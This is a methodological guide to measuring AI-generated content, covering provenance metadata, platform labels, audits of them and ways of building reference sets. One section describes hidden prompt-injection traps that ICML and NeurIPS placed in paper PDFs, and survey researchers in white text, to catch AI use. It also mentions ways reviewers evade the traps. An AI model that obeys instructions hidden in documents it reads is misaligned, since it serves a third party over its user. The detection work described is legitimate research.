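| Invalid record | Invalid, with the reason and any AI declaration it contains |
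| No record | No record found; origin unknown |

"Camera-signed" is a weaker claim than "human-made". If someone photographs an AI-generated image on a screen, the camera will sign the photo, and the metadata will correctly record that a camera took it.

A record marked invalid should include the reason, because different reasons mean different things. In the beach picture, a broken hash would mean that someone edited the file after its manifest declared it AI-generated, and the declaration would probably still be right. A revoked certificate casts doubt on the signer. An expired certificate may mean only that the researcher checked too late. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

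Researchers should check files on the day they collect them and save the full output with the tool's name, version and trust list. Running a second tool on a sample shows how often the two disagree. Researchers should also keep the original download, since resaving a picture can destroy its metadata.

Some companies also keep copies of their manifests, which software can find through a watermark in the image or a fingerprint computed from it. A recovered manifest can identify an AI image that has lost its metadata. Recovered manifests need a separate code, because the match may be to an earlier version of the image and the hash won't show what has changed since.

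## Reading platform labels

Most social media sites strip C2PA metadata from uploads, but some read it first and show a label in its place. For many posts, that label is the only sign of AI that an outside researcher can collect. The label is hard to interpret because the same wording can appear for four different reasons.

### What can trigger a label

Suppose the travel agency's generated beach picture appears on Instagram with the label "AI info". There are four possible explanations:

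1. The agency switched on the AI label when it uploaded the picture. The label is then a disclosure, and depends on the agency's honesty and its understanding of Instagram's rules.
2. Instagram found C2PA metadata or an IPTC tag in the file. The evidence then comes from the image generator's provider.
3. The agency made the picture with an AI tool from Meta, Instagram's owner. Meta then knows the origin for certain, but only for its own tools.
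4. A classifier, meaning a detector that the platform runs on uploads, judged that AI made the picture. The label is then an estimate and may be wrong.

Posts that a platform's classifier has labelled as AI-generated are probably easy for other detectors to recognise, so a test set full of them makes a detector's sensitivity look too high. Researchers testing a detector should leave these posts out or report results for them separately.

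Whether that is possible depends on the platform. The table shows what Rijsbosch and colleagues could find out in August 2026.

| Platform | Wording of the label | What a researcher can learn about the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | "AI info" | Whether the creator or the platform applied it, but not whether both did |
| TikTok | "Creator labeled as AI-generated" or "Contains AI-generated media" | Whether the creator, the platform or both applied it |
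| X | "Made with AI" or "Made with Grok Imagine" | Only that X's own tool made the content, if the second wording appears |
| YouTube | "AI" | Usually nothing, though the description sometimes names a source such as OpenAI |

When TikTok applies a label itself, it may have recognised its own AI effects or read C2PA metadata. X doesn't name any of its detection methods.

The platforms' official research interfaces do not include AI labels, so the team had to scrape them from each post's metadata or web page. On Instagram 40% of the labels, and on YouTube 18%, appeared only in the post's description, so a researcher working from screenshots would miss them.

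Many platforms have no labels to collect. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the published rules of 40 popular platforms in spring 2025 and found that only 18 platforms had rules on labelling. On the other 22, a missing label doesn't indicate whether content is AI-generated.

### Uploading known AI files

An upload test shows how well a platform labels content without the creator's help, because the researchers know that AI made every file. On 21 September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten popular tools for a "hyperrealistic" image and video of a person walking down the street. Three tools could produce only one of the two, so there were 17 files. The team posted them from an empty account, waited 24 hours and recorded which had a label. YouTube received only the eight videos.

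| Platform | Uploads | Labelled | Rate | Tools whose files got no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 | 82% | Kling |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 | 63% | Grok, Kling, OpenAI |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 | 59% | Luma, OpenAI, Runway |
| X | 17 | 7 | 41% | Adobe, CapCut, HappyHorse, Kling, Luma, Meta AI |
| All | 59 | 36 | 61% | |

Missing metadata explains few of the failures. Only Luma's two files lacked a machine-readable mark, and excluding those, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%). TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it labelled neither of OpenAI's files, which both had it. YouTube labelled Luma's video, so it must have used something other than metadata. Only Gemini's files got a label on every platform.

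The test was small, using one or two files per tool and one account on one day. It also gave every tool about the same weight. If most AI videos on TikTok come from CapCut, which has the same owner and whose files TikTok did label, TikTok's real labelling rate could be well above 59%. But the test files came straight from the generators, while real posts are often edited or screenshotted first, which makes them harder for a platform to recognise.

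The team then downloaded the posts. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checkers can find. TikTok had added new metadata, including C2PA records, to the files it labelled. C2PA metadata in a TikTok download may therefore be a copy of TikTok's label, so a researcher shouldn't count the two as separate evidence.

### What the labels missed in ordinary posts

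The same audit also looked at posts by other people. At the end of August 2026, the team searched each platform for 20 keywords and collected 150 posts per keyword. Fifteen keywords related to social risks, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". Removing duplicates, older posts and posts with several pictures or videos left 10,722 posts.

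Three of the researchers annotated a random sample of 500 posts, with 100 risk-keyword posts and 25 AI-keyword posts from each platform. All three coded the first 50, and two coded each of the rest. The pairs agreed 83% of the time on whether the content was generated or manipulated, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.55 for whether the content realistically imitated a genuine recording. The team settled every disagreement by discussion.

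The annotators found 177 generated or manipulated posts, 75 of which were deepfakes. The risk keywords turned up 43 of the deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. With so few posts, the true rate for deepfakes found this way could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 47%. Disagreement among the annotators matters less, since the rate would rise only to 37% if five of the unlabelled deepfakes turned out not to be deepfakes.

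The paper's summary describes these as labels that the platforms applied. However, the 33% appears to include labels that creators switched on, because X and YouTube don't show who applied a label. If so, the platforms' own detection would account for less than a third. The 33% excludes disclosures in captions, but only one of these deepfakes mentioned AI in its caption.

The annotators coded a post as AI-generated only when the signs were clear, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. If few of those have labels, the true labelling rate is below 33%. Platforms also put an AI label on five posts that the annotators had coded as "unclear" or "no signs". Those labels could be mistakes, or the platforms could have had evidence that the annotators didn't.

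The share of posts with a label depended heavily on the search keyword. In the full set of 10,722 posts, 74% of Instagram posts found with AI keywords had a label, compared with 19% of those found with risk keywords. On X, the shares were 18% and 1%. These percentages cover all posts, whether or not AI made them, so they don't measure how much AI content gets labelled. They do show that a researcher who collects posts through hashtags like #madewithai will find many labels but learn little about labelling elsewhere on the platform.

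### Why the earlier audits disagree

Earlier audits measured different things, so "labelled" in the table follows each audit's own definition. Two of the audits were upload tests by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception.

| Audit | What the percentage is a share of | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI posts that annotators found in search results | About half on TikTok, 3 of 13 on Instagram |
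| Kuipers, 2025 | All videos with an AI hashtag | 52% on YouTube Shorts, 37% on TikTok |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 uploads of known AI content | 33% over five platforms |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Uploads of known AI content | 67% on LinkedIn and on Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Uploads of known AI content | 61% over four platforms |
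| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | Deepfakes found with risk keywords | 33% |

One 33% figure is for files that the researchers had just generated and the other is for deepfakes that strangers posted, so the two are unrelated.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 audit by AI Forensics of the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. Annotators judged the posts without seeing their labels or hashtags. On TikTok, the audit counted an AI hashtag in the caption as a label because TikTok's rules accept one as a disclosure. Rijsbosch and colleagues didn't count captions, so the same post could count as labelled in one audit and unlabelled in the other.

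The AI Forensics rates are also less settled than "about half" suggests. On 26 June, 62% of AI videos in the Spanish TikTok results had a label or other disclosure, compared with 23% in the Polish results. On TikTok, 53% of videos that were entirely AI-generated had a label, compared with 17% of those that mixed AI and real footage. On Instagram, the labelling rate of 3 in 13 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 54%. AI content made up under 5% of Instagram results, compared with roughly 25% on TikTok, which is the figure used in the first section. The chance that an unlabelled Instagram post in these results was AI-generated is therefore about 4% or less, far below the 20% calculated in that section.

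All but one of the labels on TikTok came from creators, though TikTok had told EU regulators that it labelled over 4 million AI-generated videos within a year. Both statements can be true, because a large number of labels doesn't show how many AI videos went unlabelled.

For the master's thesis *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Delft University of Technology, 2025), Kuipers collected 12,315 videos through hashtags such as #aiart. The percentages in the table are shares of all these videos, including some that AI didn't make. Nearly a quarter of the TikToks that Kuipers checked by hand were not AI-generated, and many TikToks in the sample were tutorials about AI tools.

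Kuipers hand-checked 154 labelled and 154 unlabelled videos from each platform. On TikTok, 151 of the labelled videos and 74 of the unlabelled ones needed a label under TikTok's rules. Unlabelled videos made up 63% of Kuipers' whole TikTok collection, so after weighting the two groups by their real sizes, an estimated 54% or so of the videos that needed a label had one. The unweighted rate is higher, at 67% (151 of 225), because the hand check included equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled videos.

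Of the 154 labelled YouTube Shorts, 105 didn't need a label, nearly all because they showed clearly unrealistic scenes, which YouTube's rules exempt. These labels would be errors in a study of deepfakes, but a study that counts all AI content should keep them. Creators also label differently across platforms. Kuipers found eight creators active on both YouTube and TikTok, one of whom labelled almost every YouTube Short and almost no TikToks.

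The Indicator audits are the closest to Rijsbosch and colleagues' September upload test, but their rankings are very different. Instagram came last in Indicator's March 2026 audit, with 15 of 105 images labelled, and first in the September test. The choice of AI tools doesn't explain the difference. Indicator used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Instagram labelled all five files from those companies in the September test, which used ten tools. Instagram may have improved its detection. The upload method may also matter, since Indicator found that the device used to upload a file affected whether it got a label.

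Results for the other platforms changed too. IPTC reports that YouTube labelled every OpenAI file in the March audit but missed the only one it received in September. One file is too few to show that YouTube got worse, but averaging the two audits would hide the difference between them.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label on real photographs

Mistakes also happen in the other direction. In May 2024 Meta began labeling far more images, video and audio on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the company added a label when people disclosed AI use or when it detected an industry-standard AI signal in an image.

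Photo-editing software can add metadata indicating AI use to a file after a small AI edit. Instagram therefore put "Made with AI" on real photographs that someone had only retouched, and photographers complained. The metadata may well have been accurate, but "made" was the wrong word for a retouched photograph.

Meta changed the wording of its AI label to "AI info" in July 2024, according to the website Techyes, but the new label still covered both lightly retouched and fully generated images. In September, Meta moved the label for AI-edited content from under the user's name to a menu in the corner of the post. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024), the move was meant to make the label look less like a penalty for photographers who use AI features in Lightroom or Photoshop.

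A researcher with Instagram data from May to September 2024 should assume that some labelled posts are real photographs. Someone who recorded only visible labels would also see fewer labelled posts after September, even if people posted the same pictures as before.

Meta reported that in October 2024, the month after the change, over 330 million pieces of content on Instagram had an AI label that at least one user saw. Meta warns that the count may leave out some AI-edited content, and it gives no total number of posts, so readers can't calculate the share that was labeled.

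### Community notes

Community Notes are short corrections that users of X write under posts they consider misleading. Some label a picture or video as AI-generated. These notes are a useful source because the label comes from someone other than the author, the provider or the platform.

A 2025 study by Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs, summarised in Indicator's research library *Prevalence, effects, formats, and labeling of AI-generated deceptive content*, found AI-generated content in 5% of about 90,000 misleading posts. Chrysidis and colleagues studied five years of notes and found, according to a summary by Rijsbosch and colleagues, that 11% of notes referred to AI-generated content, while only 1% of the posts mentioned AI in their captions. Notes evidently identify much AI content that posters didn't disclose.

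Community Notes can't show how common AI content is on X, because people write notes about posts that mislead and attract attention. A pretty AI-generated landscape is unlikely to get one. Even among misleading posts, Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that those with AI content were more likely to go viral and to be about lighter subjects such as entertainment. Posts with notes would therefore be an unusual mix on which to test a detector.

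A note can also be wrong. In an experiment by Microsoft researchers with 12,500 participants, people distinguished real images from AI-generated ones only 62% of the time. A note that links to the clip's original upload, where its maker says it is AI-generated, is much better evidence than one that points to odd-looking hands. Researchers should record what each note cites and check the post themselves before using it as ground truth. A post without a note should stay labeled "origin unknown".

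### When the rules change

The share of posts with an AI label depends on both prevalence and the labelling rate. If no human-made post has a label, then

share labelled = prevalence × labelling rate.

If the share of posts labelled as AI-generated doubles from 8% to 16%, there could be twice as much AI content, or creators and platforms could be labelling twice as much of it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that newer posts in their data were steadily more likely to have a label. They suggest more AI uploads, better detection and more labelling by creators as possible causes, but their data can't distinguish between these causes.

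Platforms keep changing what they label and where the label appears, and each change can create a jump or a drop.

| When | What changed | Likely effect on a count of labels |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Meta moved the label for AI-edited content into a menu | Fewer visible labels |
| Between June 2025 and August 2026 | Instagram's website began to show AI labels, which had appeared only in the app | A jump from zero for anyone collecting from the website |
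| May 2026 | YouTube began to label realistic AI videos when the creator had said nothing | More labels |
| October 2026 | YouTube began to label AI-generated music | More labels, including on videos whose pictures are real |
| December 2026 | Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI content that its creator hadn't labelled | More labels from creators |

*The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) tracks how and when the big platforms label AI-generated content, and its log of changes can help to date a jump in older data.

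YouTube's change in May is clearly visible in the data from Rijsbosch and colleagues, who found a sharp increase in labels on videos uploaded from July 2026 onwards. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) explains that the company also moved labels for realistic content to a more prominent place. A study of visible labels would therefore find more of them even without the new detection. Creators can remove an automatic label they think is wrong, unless YouTube's own tools made the video or its C2PA metadata says it is fully AI-generated. The labels that creators can't remove are better evidence, but outside researchers often can't tell which those are.

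Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube labels AI-generated music*, reports that YouTube labels songs that its system classifies as mostly AI-made. A holiday video with real footage and an AI-generated song might therefore have an AI label, so a study of AI video should code labels for sound separately.

Instagram announced its new AI labelling rule on 2 December 2026. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, the rule covers images and videos that show realistic people and scenes. Hutchinson adds that Instagram already required labels on all AI-generated content, but according to an earlier Meta help page, images didn't need them. The requirement therefore seems to be new for still images, and an unlabelled AI image from November probably broke no rule.

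Instagram expects the change to produce more labels. It also admits that its systems may misjudge some posts and lets creators ask for a review. A photographer whose real picture keeps disappearing from recommendations might add an AI label just to get it recommended again.

The rule also changes which posts a researcher sees. Of the 1,000 posts in the first section, 200 are AI-generated and 80 of those carry a label. Suppose Instagram detects 60 of the 120 unlabelled AI posts and stops recommending them. A researcher who collects recommended posts now finds 940 posts, 140 of them AI-generated. The labelling rate appears to rise from 40% to 57% and prevalence to drop from 20% to 15%, although creators posted and labelled exactly as before.

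Instagram introduced an "AI creator" label for whole accounts in May 2026. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*, accounts that feature an AI-generated person must now add an "AI-generated profile" label or lose reach. If their creators stop labelling individual posts as a result, a study that reads only post labels will undercount their AI-generated posts.

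A researcher can roughly separate growth in AI content from growth in labelling by checking the same posts twice. Suppose that of 1,000 posts from October 2026, 80 had a label in November and 100 had one in January. The set contains no new posts, so labelling must have increased by a quarter. If the labelled share of newly uploaded posts doubled over the same period, from 8% to 16%, the increase in labelling would account for a factor of 1.25 and growth in AI content for the remaining factor of 1.6.

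The figure of 1.6 is probably too high. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on posts from before the platforms' current systems, so platforms may well label old content retroactively, but few creators probably do. Labelling of new posts has therefore probably grown by more than a quarter, so AI content explains less of the rise.

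## Building a reference set that does not depend on public labels

To find out how much AI content the labels miss, researchers need a reference set, a collection of items whose origin they know without relying on a public label. It should contain positives (AI-made items) and negatives (human-made items), and both should resemble what people actually post. No single method produces such a set.

### Generating the AI content

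The most certain positive examples are those researchers generate themselves by prompting a model, saving its output, and recording the model, prompt and date.

Matching AI-generated items to human-written ones stops a detector from scoring well just by telling topics apart. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors…*, gave a model the title, subtitle, length and publication of 150 published articles and had it write a counterpart to each, so the two versions covered the same subject at about the same length.

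Generated items are also useful for choosing a detector's settings. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes how the organisers checked Pangram before rejecting papers for heavy AI use. Pangram classifies a document in chunks of 250 to 350 words, and it flagged every chunk of ten papers that ChatGPT had written. The organisers wanted smaller chunks, so that a few AI sentences wouldn't get a whole page flagged. Pangram flagged an average of only 62% of the ten papers' text with chunks of about 50 words and 91% with chunks of about 100, so they chose 100.

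They also had GPT-5.5 edit passages from ten older human papers in 12 ways, ranging from proofreading to writing a passage from a one-sentence plan. Pangram flagged none of the edits that the rules allowed. But with only ten passages, a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such edits would still have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes.

The main weakness of reference text that researchers generate themselves is that their prompts differ from other people's. In July 2026 Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on AI text from simple prompts and on AI text that imitated a particular author. According to the news site The Decoder, the detectors caught nearly all of the plain text but missed up to one in five of the imitations, and between 24% and 29% of the imitations of scientific writing. If a detector catches 99% of plain AI text and 80% of imitations, and half of the AI text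 in circulation imitates someone, its true sensitivity is about 90%, but testing it only on text from simple prompts would give 99%.

Human editing is harder to reproduce because a person has to do it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, combined 24 public datasets into a collection of 36,427 documents. AI had supplied both the ideas and the words in 16,149 of them. Only 50 were texts in which people had put a model's ideas into their own words.

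Generated sets also go out of date with each new model. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia therefore recommend publishing a recipe instead of a fixed collection. The recipe lists the human starting material, prompts, models and editing steps, so another team can rerun it with newer models.

### Content from before ChatGPT

Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is almost certainly human-written. A few people already had access to its predecessor, GPT-3, so a cutoff at the end of 2019 is safer if enough material exists. For images, the cutoff should fall before the summer of 2022, when Midjourney and Stable Diffusion became publicly available.

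The date on a web page doesn't prove when its text was written, because the owner may have changed the text since. Epoch AI took its human-written blog posts and fiction from copies that the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had saved before 2022, and its human-written scientific texts from arXiv. A coding agent compared each passage with its source word by word and checked the publication date.

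Desai and colleagues found that someone had added AI-written summaries to some of the "pre-2022" web text in their collection, which also contained spam that appeared to be machine-translated. They excluded 2,002 supposedly human-written documents when measuring false positives, mainly because they suspected machine translation.

Old content is most convincing as a reference when it closely resembles the new content under study. NeurIPS used 159 papers from the 2022 edition of FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing whose papers read much like position papers. Pangram gave none of them a substantial AI score. Finding no false positives among 159 papers is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.9%, so this control alone can't confirm the rate below 0.1% that NeurIPS cites from other audits.

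A low error rate on old text may not hold for current text. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Desai and colleagues used as a detector, wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents in their collection, but it flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human. Gemini may make more mistakes on recent writing, or Pangram may have missed some AI articles. The researchers can't tell which because they can't verify who wrote the articles.

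People's writing changes too, partly because they read so much AI text. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, give this as a reason not to judge new peer reviews against old ones. The drift may be small for some features. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of commercial web content, tried to predict the period of human-written posts from their structure and did no better than chance. That test did not cover vocabulary or topics.

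Dates in the text can also give the answer away. In 9.5% of its explanations for verdicts on human documents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated AI writing tools. When Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, the three strongest models they tested each changed at most four verdicts about who wrote the words or had the ideas. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 30 of its 190 verdicts about the ideas, nearly all to "AI".

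If the human-written articles date from 2019 and the AI-generated ones from 2026, a detector may learn to tell the years apart instead of telling human writing from AI writing. Researchers can reduce this problem by generating the AI articles from the titles of the old human-written ones.

### Recording people as they write

Logs of people's writing, like those Dycke and colleagues collected, are the best source of mixed human and AI texts with reliable labels for each sentence. They can also record the time of each keystroke.

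Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, analysed CoAuthor, a public collection of 1,447 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3. Because the log marks each insertion as the writer's or the model's, they could calculate that 93% of the characters the model inserted were still in the final texts.

A log without those marks is much less useful. AI insertions averaged 68 characters and the writers' own bursts of typing averaged 36, but the sizes overlapped a lot. The average AI insertion was longer than 95% of the writer's own bursts in only 19% of sessions. Timing alone did identify sessions in which someone pasted in nearly a whole essay, but Davalos and Zhang had to simulate those sessions because no public dataset contains real ones.

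Retyping is the biggest gap in this method, because someone who slowly copies an AI text from a phone leaves a log that looks like ordinary typing. Supervising the writers closes the gap, as does using logs from before language models, such as the 5.1 million keystrokes that Davalos and Zhang analysed from 487 programming students in 2019.

Paying people to write without recording them is riskier. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner et al., 2025) describes a pilot survey in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. They may not all have used AI, but a chatbot had obviously written some of the answers. The paper also cites an experiment in which up to 24% of online workers used a language model after being asked not to. A researcher who commissions "human" essays online could therefore end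 up with a set of negatives in which nearly a quarter of the essays are AI-assisted.

Recording writing sessions at least lets researchers remove those that appear to involve AI help. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) started with 891 logged sessions of people editing abstracts and dropped 22 for this reason.

Several products now record how a text was written, including Turnitin Clarity and Grammarly Authorship. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source platform that also logs when a writer leaves the window and issues a signed certificate for the finished text. In their survey, the people who checked certificates rated the system 4.36 out of 5, but the writers rated it 3.73, and some disliked being recorded in such detail. The people who agree to be recorded may therefore not be typical writers.

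People may also write differently when they expect their text to be checked. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote short opinion pieces on remote work with a Claude chatbot available. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text, and nine did not. Tabach alternated the two conditions by participant number instead of assigning them at random.

Each of the 41 finished texts has a score, based on the chat logs, for how much it overlapped with the chatbot's replies, where 1 means an exact copy. The median was 0.95 for the warned writers and 0.98 for the others, so most people in both groups had pasted in a reply almost unchanged. Warned writers spent an average of 693 seconds on each text, compared with 571 for the others. Several warned writers, but no unwarned ones, wrote without the chatbot.

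Then 251 judges looked at pairs of texts, one from each group, and picked the one they thought a human had written. Across 1,999 comparisons, they picked the warned writer's text 54.13% of the time. Tabach calculates that chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 4,000 experiments. But, as Tabach acknowledges, that calculation treats every comparison as independent, although each judge made about eight and each text appeared in many.

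Much of the gap also comes from one warned participant who never used the chatbot. Without that person's two texts, the warned writers' share drops to 52.1% of about 1,820 comparisons. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, even if the comparisons were independent. The experiment is only weak evidence that a warning makes people's writing seem more human. Still, researchers who tell participants about AI checks should expect some to avoid AI, so the collected texts may contain less AI-generated writing than ordinary texts do.

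Some organisers ask for a record after the fact. NeurIPS allowed appeals on 123 papers if authors provided an online version history showing the text before and after AI edits. Only authors who kept a history can provide one, so papers with a history are a selected group.

### Human judges

Judges can label content already in circulation without help from the author or the provider. Whether their labels are good enough to serve as ground truth depends heavily on who the judges are.

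The strongest evidence for judges comes from Russell and colleagues' 2025 study, which used 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro). The judges read 300 English non-fiction articles in five rounds of 60. Half came from American publications, and half were the AI counterparts described above. The judges received no training and never learned which answers were wrong.

In the first round, four people who didn't use language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Five people who often used them for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

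Individual judges were less reliable. One of the five caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles, and none after Russell and colleagues prompted o1-pro to sound more human. Each judge also cost $2 per text, so having five people label 10,000 posts would cost $100,000.

Newer tests with larger groups are much less encouraging. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 participants judge 500 texts in ten genres. They were about 59% accurate, and practice made almost no difference. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that participants' ratings didn't separate AI-generated news from human news at all.

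Professional expertise doesn't seem to help much in recognising AI text. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Training has also had poor results, though the evidence is old. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites work on GPT-3 in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

But Wang, Xing and colleagues report in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* that 19 annotators averaged 87.6% across 16 datasets and nine languages. The difference probably reflects the choice of both judges and texts, so a researcher can't assume that one study's average applies to another.

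Adding judges doesn't make up for weak ones. If five judges are each right 59% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right only 67% of the time. In practice, the same convincing fake fools several judges at once, so the true figure would be lower.

Researchers should therefore test judges on recent items of known origin, keep those who do well, and continue to mix such items into the posts they label. Sessions should be short, because accuracy in *Can Humans Tell?* dropped after about 30 items. Even then, good judges confidently label only the posts with clear signs of AI. The experts in the platform audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues often disagreed before they discussed a post.

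### Hidden instructions

When a researcher controls a document that people are likely to paste into a chatbot, the document can contain an instruction that only the chatbot will notice. The machine-learning conference ICML used this method in 2026 to find reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain the steps:

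1. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF that told a language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for the two phrases, and a person checked every match.

ICML found AI use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no AI. These were about 1% of all reviews, but the share among reviewers who had agreed to this rule must be higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed some AI help. ICML rejected 497 papers because the reviewers responsible for them, 398 of the 506, had broken the rule. Its announcement first linked all 506 reviewers to those papers, and ICML corrected it on 26 March.

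The method, which Rao and colleagues developed, makes false alarms very rare because the organisers choose the phrases at random. A reviewer whose natural style resembles ChatGPT's is no more likely than anyone else to use the two phrases assigned to a particular paper. Chance matches are more likely when there are fewer possible phrases. One of Rao and colleagues' variants has only 1,200 possible opening lines, so up to about eight of 10,000 human reviews could match by chance. ICML's phrases can form more than ten billion pairs, and ICML put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

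These reviews are therefore excellent positives from real use, but a review without the phrases is not a reliable negative. In ICML's tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. A reviewer can also delete the phrases or describe the paper to a chatbot without uploading the PDF. The trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. ICML says the trap may have caught only the most careless users, so these reviews might be unusually easy for a detector to recognise.

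Surveys can use the same trick. Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction in white text to include the irrelevant word "hazelnut", and 16 participants (1.6%) used it in their answers. The survey's bot check flagged only two of the 16 as suspicious.

The method can damage trust. NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers in 2026, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that some reviewers noticed. Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. Another reviewer saw the same instruction in all four papers she was assigned. If the phrases were identical across papers, the guarantee from random selection would not apply. One of the phrases was "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write.

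### Providers' own logs

A company that runs a model on its own servers can record what the model produces. It could then compare public text with those records to find copies, including copies of text generated before it introduced watermarks. Some companies already do something similar for images by keeping copies of C2PA manifests.

A match still wouldn't prove that AI wrote the text. If someone asks a chatbot to correct the commas in an essay, the reply contains the whole essay, so a human text appears in the log as the model's output. The company would also have to check what the user had pasted in.

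The log also doesn't record what people did with the output. Davalos and Zhang found that only 14% of the code suggestions programmers accepted were still intact at the end, and that the programmers had discarded 62%. A researcher who treated every accepted suggestion as published AI code would greatly overcount. A researcher could also undercount, because heavily edited text may no longer match anything in the log.

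The records are also incomplete and private. No company can search another's logs, and nobody has a central log for open-weight models that people run themselves. Some services promise to store nothing, and Desai and colleagues chose such services for DeepSeek's model when they worked with confidential peer reviews. Outside researchers usually can't search a provider's logs, so they would have to trust the provider's report of a match.

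Logging a tool that the institution controls is more practical. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia suggest that conferences route permitted AI use through approved tools and consult the logs when a question arises. If the logs are complete enough, the conference can check how AI was used instead of inferring it from the text. But the logs cover only people who use the approved tools, and those who want to hide their AI use will use other tools.

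### Which source to use for what

| Source | Trustworthy positives? | Trustworthy negatives? | How closely it resembles content in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content the researcher generates | Yes, certain | No | Low with simple prompts and no human editing; better with varied prompts and real editors |
| Content from before late 2022 | No | Yes, nearly certain if an archived copy confirms the date | High for its time, but topics and style have changed |
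| Recorded writing | Yes, including mixed texts | Yes, if supervision rules out retyping | Moderate; volunteers do short tasks and know that someone is recording them |
| Human judges | Only from judges who pass tests on recent items | Only from the same judges, and less safely, because convincing fakes pass as human | High, since they can label real posts, but confident labels favour obvious cases |
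| Hidden instructions | Yes, if the phrases are random and a person checks each match | No | High for reviews or survey answers, but skewed towards careless copying |
| Providers' logs | Yes for close matches, if the user didn't supply the text | No | Potentially high, but limited to one provider and rarely open to outsiders |

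## Working out what the labels miss

Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 posts. AI generated 2,000 of them, and the people who posted 400 of those disclosed it. The researcher can see the 400 disclosures but can't tell which of the 9,600 unlabelled posts are the other 1,600 AI posts.

Machine-learning researchers call this positive-unlabelled data, because some items are known positives and the rest are unknown. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, describe a database of proteins with a certain function. A biologist asked to name proteins without that function can only answer "all other proteins", although some of those have the function and nobody has entered them yet.

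Unlabelled posts have to be classed as unknown even when they look suspicious. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed change to an open-source media player that added 8,770 lines of code and carried no AI signature. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, and over 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion, and the evidence doesn't settle who was right.

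### Dividing by the labelling rate

The labelling rate, which was *r* in the first section's formula, is usually called *c* in this literature. In the example it is 400 out of 2,000, or 0.2. A researcher who knows *c* can recover the prevalence from the share of posts with a label, which is 4%:

prevalence = labelled share / *c* = 4% / 0.2 = 20%.

This assumes that every label is correct. If 40 of the 400 disclosures turned out to be tutorials or jokes, the labelled share would be 3.6% and the prevalence 18%.

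The difficulty is that the posts don't reveal *c*. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain that few labels can mean either few positives or a low labelling rate. All four rows of this table fit the same 400 disclosures:

| Labelling rate | AI posts | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,000 | 40% |
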